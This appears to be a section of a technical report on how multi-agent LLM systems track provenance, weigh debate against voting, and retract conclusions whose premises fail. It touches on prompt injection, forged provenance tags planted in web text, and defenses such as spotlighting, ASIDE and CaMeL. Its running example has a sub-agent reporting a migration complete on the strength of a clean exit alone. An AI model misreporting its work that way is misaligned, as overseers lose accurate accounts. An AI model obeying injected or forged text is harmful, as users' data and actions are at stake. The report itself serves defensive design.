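In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that most of the benefit came from having several answers to count, rather than from the discussion. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1% over seven test sets. Five copies averaged 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a simple vote on their first answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

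Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, discussion doesn't change an agent's average belief in the right answer. Suppose an agent gives 6 units of weight to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It reads answers from five peers who are each right 60% of the time, and adds one unit to whichever answer each peer gives. On average it adds 3 units to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one, so the right answer has 9 of 15 units, which is still 60%. A particular discussion can still raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer.

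The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites it alongside another proof from the same year, which shows that discussion does help on average when some agent's response strongly fits the truth. The two proofs are compatible because the second allows a good response to be more persuasive than a bad one.

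Other work identifies what could give true answers that advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate improves beliefs on average if agents express more confidence when they are right. It also shows that more varied first answers raise the chance of success from the start. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar improvement from training agents so that their private criticism of one another's answers tends to favour the truth.

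Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give a formula for the gain over a vote:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L.

- H is the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote misses it, and R is the fraction of these that debate recovers.
- N is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction on which debate finds it anyway.
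- V is the share that the vote gets right, and L is the fraction of these that debate spoils.

Suppose a vote gets 70 out of 100 questions right, misses an available right answer on 15, and has no right answer to choose on the other 15. If debate recovers 6 of the missed answers and finds none for the last 15 questions, it gets more right than the vote only if it changes fewer than 6 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones.

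Zhao and colleagues found that debate produced no gain with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. Across eight test sets, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote among twenty answers. Most of that gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The average gain on the other seven sets was 0.8 points.

In all of these debates, every agent could read the full question. When agents hold different facts, they need to discuss them, because a vote on first answers can't use what only one agent knows. Discussion can then correct an error only if an agent states the right answer or the fact behind it, and the others can recognise that it is better than what they have.

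The fourth agent in the migration meets both conditions if it posts its list of eleven tables with the query that produced it, because any of the others can rerun the query. If it posts only "I think a table is missing", the group can only weigh that opinion against three others.

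## Provenance tags and links back to primary data

The fourth agent's list of eleven tables is useful to the others because it comes with the query that produced it. A provenance tag attaches the same kind of information to any item in an agent's context. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what it is based on, and a tag is a short version that software can read.

### What a tag should record

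A useful tag has five fields:

- the source, meaning the person, program or model that produced the item, with any conditions that limited what it could see;
- the kind (observation, first-hand report, relayed report or inference);
- the earlier items that this one rests on;
- the time at which the source produced it;
- a pointer to the raw output, such as a file name or the identifier of a tool call.

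The table gives tags, with invented details, for the four items in the migration example. It also includes the script's exit status, which the sub-agent saw but did not pass on.

| Item | Source | Kind | Rests on | Time | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Script exited without an error | Copying script | Observation | Nothing earlier | 21:46 | `copy.log` |
| 2. "Migration complete" | Sub-agent | Inference | Item 1 | 21:47 | `copy.log` |
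| 3. "Migration complete" | Orchestrator's notes | Relayed report | Item 2 | 21:49 | `copy.log` |
| 4. Eleven table names | Query under the account `reader` | Observation | Nothing earlier | 21:52 | `query-17.txt` |
| 5. "The migration script always finishes" | Wiki page, author unknown | Report, basis unknown | Unknown | March 2024 | Saved copy of the page |

With these tags, the orchestrator can see that its own note adds nothing to the sub-agent's message, and that the message is based only on a clean exit. The query ran six minutes after the script stopped, so it did not run too early. The `reader` account may still lack permission to see the twelfth table. The orchestrator can find out by opening `copy.log`, which is no longer available only in the sub-agent's context window. None of this requires estimating how trustworthy the sub-agent is.

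Slack uses a simpler version. Its Director files each note in a journal as a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis, and can cite the evidence behind it. The journal adds the time and the stage of the investigation to each note. Slack's example of an observation is "Multiple failed logins preceded the successful authentication". Under this report's definitions, that would be an inference if the Director reached it by comparing log entries. Developers who connect two systems therefore need to check that both use the same word for the same kind of item.

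### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing such as a file, a dataset or a message. An activity happens over a period of time and can use or generate entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity.

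In PROV's terms, the copying run is an activity, and the log it generated is an entity. Writing the report is another activity, which used the exit status and generated the message. The sub-agent is the agent responsible for both activities, and it acted on behalf of the orchestrator. The orchestrator's note is an entity derived from the message.

PROV describes how an item came about, but not whether anything justifies it. For example, "Migration complete" could be derived from a log that contradicts it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore proposes nine relations for AI agents, most of them based on PROV. Two of them, "support" and "contradict", have no counterpart in PROV because they compare the content of two items.

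The survey also classifies links by how they were recorded. The harness logs some as the agent runs, and a person or model infers others afterwards. The agent declares the rest itself, for example by adding a citation, and the survey treats these as the weakest. A single tag can include all three kinds. In the migration, the harness can fill in the time and source of "Migration complete", but the sub-agent would probably have to state that the message is based on the exit status.

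A complete log can show that the orchestrator received the sub-agent's message, but learning whether the message changed the answer would require rerunning the orchestrator without it.

### The algebra of shared support

Suppose the orchestrator opens the log and finds that the script recorded eleven copied tables. It can now conclude that a table is missing by comparing the user's figure of twelve (a) with either the query's eleven names (b) or the script's log (d).

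Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced a notation for such cases in database queries. Items that a derivation needs together are multiplied, and alternative derivations are added:

a·b + a·d.

Setting an item to 0 and the others to 1 shows whether the conclusion still has support without that item. If the query is useless because its account could not see every table, b is 0 and the expression equals 1, so the conclusion still has support. If the user miscounted and the old database had only eleven tables, a is 0 and the expression equals 0, so the conclusion has no support. The two derivations are not independent because both need a, which is easier to see after factoring the expression into a·(b + d).

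The same expression can be used to calculate probabilities. Suppose a is right with probability 0.95, b and d are each right with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one derivation is sound is

0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94.

An orchestrator that treated the derivations as independent would give each one a 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 chance of succeeding, and would calculate the chance that at least one succeeds as 1 − 0.145² ≈ 0.98. It would put the chance that both fail at 2%, when it is really 6%.

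The factored form also helps the orchestrator choose its next check. A third list of the new database's tables, as reliable as the other two, would raise the probability from 0.94 to only 0.95. Counting the tables in the old database instead would provide an alternative to the user's figure and, if that count is also right 95% of the time, raise the probability to 0.99.

Green and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of queries, a database can compute a query's provenance expression once, substitute values later, and get the same result as rerunning the query on those values. The proof does not carry over to agents, because the class excludes queries that depend on a row being absent and a language model's inference is not a database query, but the notation is still useful. Since a model can misread a correct log, one remedy is to give each inference its own factor in the expression.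 If the same model drew two inferences, their errors may also be correlated.

### Withdrawing what rests on a premise

An agent also needs to update its conclusions when something they depend on no longer holds. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that does this. The program stores each belief with one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the program reconsiders every belief that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

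In the example, if the query is lost, "a table is missing" stays in because the log still supports it. If the user's figure of twelve goes out, so do the conclusion and any advice that depends on it, such as postponing the switch-off.

A justification can also require some belief to be out. The orchestrator could accept "Migration complete" because the script exited cleanly, as long as it does not believe a table is missing. If it comes to believe that one is, "Migration complete" automatically goes out, and so does any plan to switch off the old database that was based on it. The orchestrator would not have to remember that the plan came from the sub-agent's message.

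*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to conversations with language models. One model reads each message and classifies it, for example as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. Ordinary software then updates a record of what each claim depends on and whether it still holds. A new statement counts as grounded only if every claim it depends on still holds.

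This rule is stricter than Doyle's. If one entry for "a table is missing" listed a, b and d, it would lose its standing if b did, even though a and d are enough to support it. Each derivation therefore needs its own entry.

In one test, five models answered questions about the current values in a long stream of facts, over a third of which were later replaced. The models answered 46% to 95% of the simple questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, and 94% to 98% with the map. On questions that required several facts, the map raised accuracy from 4–13% to 64–74%. The benchmark supplied the updates in structured form for these runs. When GPT-4o extracted them from plain text instead, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points for the three models tested on the two shorter streams.

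The gains were smaller in ordinary long conversations. When somebody had later revised a relevant premise, answers scored 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When every premise still stood, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353, so the map made no clear difference. The map also can't detect a false premise that nobody has withdrawn. If the participants have accepted a false "Migration complete", a statement that rests on it still counts as grounded.

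Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied stored verdicts that become wrong without anyone contradicting them. In their example, a software library passes a check because a model it uses passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked but doesn't name the model or the library. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the agent finds the old verdict and publishes the library.

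The Tether system records with each verdict the exact versions of the objects that verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a passing verdict, Tether checks all of the verdict's dependencies. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees "unsettled" instead of "passed".

In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the objects whose failure was further up the chain. Agents with Tether published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Agents that discarded every stored verdict after any failure were equally safe but made 32% more checks than those with Tether.

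These results depend on recording the links correctly. When users described the dependencies in a different session from the verdict, agents with Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the affected objects. An agent can record what a conclusion is based on much more easily while drawing it than it can reconstruct the link later.

### Memory with types

In the earlier chain of hand-offs, "one not checked" became a stored fact that the company's records were in the new database. Several recent memory systems store different kinds of material separately to prevent this.

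He and Yu use nine types in three groups. The first group contains observed events and reports attributed to a known source. The second contains what the system derives from its records, including calculations, interpretations and recorded beliefs. The third contains unverified material, such as hypotheses, unchecked search results and the model's own general knowledge. Nothing that rests on unverified material can move into the first group, however often a model summarises it.

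He and Yu count two claims as independent only if their origins are entirely separate. The two derivations of "a table is missing" would not count as independent because both use the user's figure. He and Yu's rule for withdrawing support also fits the algebra, since a claim keeps its support as long as at least one complete derivation survives.

He and Yu tested their typed rules on 24 hand-written cases. In 19 of them, the agent should not have stated the claim without qualification. A rule that accepted everything let all 19 through, and a rule based on simple source tags let 18 through. The typed rules let none through and still passed the five properly supported claims. But He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, and the test didn't use a language model. It therefore shows that the program follows its specification, but doesn't show whether a model could assign the right types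 to real text.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) tests a typed memory with language models. The memory stores raw evidence, search cues and claims separately, and only claims with supporting evidence count as facts. The system did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks of long conversations, especially on questions that required tracking sources. These benchmarks measure whether the agent answers correctly, so they don't directly measure how often it makes unsupported claims.

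*Eywa* (2026) keeps the original evidence unchangeable and treats the facts a model extracts from it as a revisable index. *CivicBench* (2026) keeps a ledger that traces every assertion back to a tool's output and keeps unresolved conflicts visible. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), several systems already keep some link to their sources, which range from individual passages to whole episodes of conversation.

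Evidence on how well these parts work together is scarce. *From Agent Traces to Trust* examined 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance.

### When a model writes the provenance

The simplest way to get a provenance tag is to ask the model which text its answer came from. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested this on 2,500 question-document pairs by asking models to list the sentences behind an answer, then asking the question again with only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

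Lin and colleagues report average failure rates of 35%, 26% and 47% for model-written provenance. They summarise this as roughly half, but "a quarter to a half" would be more accurate. All three models they tested are old, and newer ones may do better.

BLIP instead searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, where removing any sentence would change the answer. Finding such a set by removing one sentence at a time took over two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens. BLIP's search takes about as much computation as answering the original question.

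An excerpt that reproduces an answer may still be poor evidence for it. If an orchestrator answered "yes" because it read "Migration complete", those two words would reproduce the answer. This test can show which text is enough to produce an answer, but someone still has to judge whether the text justifies it, which is the question the Grounded Monitor's labels address.

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to compare each sentence the agent writes with passages from the agent's context and pick the passage closest in meaning, without querying the model. If no passage matches well, the program attributes more of the sentence to the model's own knowledge.

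On Chinese web questions, the program identified the correct type of source (the user, the web or the model) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. The test covered only 63 to 70 sentences per model. In longer sessions assembled from the same questions, accuracy was 55% to 63%. A program of this kind could also link a false sentence to a log that contradicts it, because their wording can be similar. For example, "All twelve tables copied" closely resembles "Eleven of twelve tables copied". The link would still help an engineer find the mistake, but it shouldn't count as support.

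Some tags also include the model's confidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) found that models from four open families reported more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. Stated confidence scored 0.28 to 0.36 at telling the two apart, where guessing would score 0.5. A measure of the model's uncertainty about each token scored 0.757. It is probably safer for software to fill in a tag's confidence field from token-level measurements like this than for the model to write a number.

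### Making labels bind

A correct tag helps only if it affects what the agent does. In the test of laundered web claims, labels on the evidence greatly improved weaker models' answers, but those models followed wrong labels too. Role probes have shown that a model may identify a speaker by style even when the surrounding tags indicate a different speaker. Researchers have developed three ways to make labels harder to ignore, mostly to stop prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions in outside text.

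Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed spotlighting, which marks outside text throughout instead of only at its start and end. In one version, software replaces every space in a web page with a symbol such as "^". The model receives instructions to treat words joined by this symbol as data and not to obey any commands in them. Another version encodes the whole text, which only more capable models can read reliably. In their experiments, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%. But it still relies on the model to follow the instruction about the symbol, and it would give a thermometer reading and a stranger's opinion the same mark.

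Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) put the label inside the network with a method called ASIDE. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently in instructions and documents. An attacker can't undo the rotation by choosing different words, because the software applies it according to where the text came from. After fine-tuning, models with this change separated instructions from data better. But only someone with access to a model's weights can add it, and the model still has to learn how to use the difference.

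The third approach tracks data outside the model. CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), uses two models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code:

1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. The second model reads outside text and extracts the values that the program needs. It can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
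4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on an agent benchmark with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), similarly labels data by how trusted it is and who may see it. When FIDES combines trusted and untrusted data, it labels the result untrusted. It can also hide untrusted text from the planning model and let another model answer only a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question.

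Suppose the user tells the orchestrator to switch off the old database if the migration is complete. A policy that bars web content from influencing this step would stop the wiki sentence from causing a shutdown, however persuasive it was. But if the policy treats the sub-agent as trusted, the sub-agent's mistaken "Migration complete" passes every check and the orchestrator switches off the database. If the policy treats the sub-agent as untrusted, it blocks the shutdown even when all twelve tables have been migrated.

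Tracking data flow therefore limits what untrusted text can cause, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true. CaMeL's second model could also misread a report and return the wrong value, and the interpreter would still attach an accurate record of where that value came from. Checking whether the tables are there requires looking at the primary data.

### Checking against the raw output

Slack's Critic examines the data behind other agents' findings. One of its four tools shows the inputs to a cited call, another shows the output, and the other two list which tools each Expert had. The Critic can therefore catch a badly designed query as well as a misread result. In Slack's sample investigation, one analyst searched the wrong place with the wrong field name, and the Critic's timeline listed this as a reason for less confidence in the independent verification. A similar reviewer in the migration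 could notice that the query ran under an account with limited permissions.

After reviewing the findings, the Critic arranges the credible ones into a timeline and drops those that do not fit. Slack argues that a hallucination can survive this step only if it fits the evidence better than any competing real observation. This gives some protection against random inventions but less against a plausible false story, as the misleading feeds made from true social media posts showed. The Critic's top grade requires support from several sources, so it is reliable only if the Critic checks whether those sources share an origin.

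An option that takes less work is to tell the orchestrator to verify a sub-agent's changes before reporting them as done. For code, the orchestrator would read the changed lines and run the relevant tests. For the migration, it would compare the tables in the two databases. The instruction should name the specific check, because general warnings have worked poorly. It should also appear right before the risky step, because reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few turns.

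Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured how much agents gain when they can open the sources of their own notes. The notes were lessons a model had drawn from earlier tasks. According to one lesson, a household task ended once an object was beside a lit lamp, but the record of the original run contradicted this. An agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could solve without any memory.

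The WikiTrace system links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. Across eight sets of tasks, agents scored 79.5 on average with no memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both lessons and links. The links also reduced the share of previously solved tasks that agents failed, from 6.5% to 4.5%. Agents with links were told when to open them, so some of the improvement may come from those instructions.

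In the three sets of text-based games and simulations, agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Their improvement over using the lessons alone was larger in runs where they opened a source, but this comparison is less reliable than the overall scores because the agents chose when to open one. The results suggest that an agent can benefit from links without following every one.

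### Wrong, forged, lost and ignored tags

Tags can be wrong from the start. A sub-agent might label its guess a first-hand report, or a web page might leave out the source it copied. Alpay and Alpay note that such a missing link makes two dependent records look separate. The harness can reduce these errors by filling in the fields it can record directly, such as the time, the tool call and the account. Fields that require judgement should remain open to challenge, and they should allow "unknown" as a value, because a model that had to choose a type for the wiki sentence would probably guess.

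Someone can also forge a tag by writing text that imitates one, such as "source: database query, kind: observation" on a web page. The harness should therefore store real tags separately and never read them from the body of a message. In Alpay and Alpay's design, a digital signature covers a record's text, type and links, so a reader can detect any later change. Without this kind of protection, anyone who relies on a trace has to trust whoever stores it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that descriptions of existing tracing systems did not report any such protection.

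If tags exist only in the context, compaction may keep the claim "Migration complete" and drop its tag. It is safer to give each item a short identifier, keep the full tag and raw output in storage, and require the summary to include the identifier. The stored output should be the original query result, not the result of a later run of the same query. If somebody deletes the original, He and Yu's design replaces it with a marker that it is unavailable, so that a later agent does not mistake a broken link for a working one.

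People may ignore even accurate tags. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 researchers to edit scholarly text written by a language model. One interface gave ordinary citations, while the other matched each claim to its evidence and marked unsupported claims. With the second interface, the researchers trusted the model less but relied on its text just as much. Checking every claim took effort, and they were working under time pressure.

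Models may also ignore tags, which is a reason to have software act on them. Wang and colleagues found that showing Tether's links to the agent was less safe and used more tokens than having the software withdraw the affected verdicts. In the migration, the harness could refuse to switch off the old database until an observation made after the script finishes shows all twelve tables. The orchestrator could still misread its tags, but that mistake would not delete anything.

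Tags take up little space by themselves. Tagging 300 tool calls at 50 tokens each adds 15,000 tokens, or 1.5% of a million-token window. Extracting links from free text can use many more. He, Hu and colleagues' system used about 495,000 tokens to process a stream of 32,000, although after about fifteen questions this was less than rereading the whole stream for each one would have used. Opening the raw output also takes time and tokens, so the earlier threshold for when a check is worth making applies here. A developer could have the harness tag every item automatically, and require the agent to open the raw output only before steps that are hard or impossible to undo.
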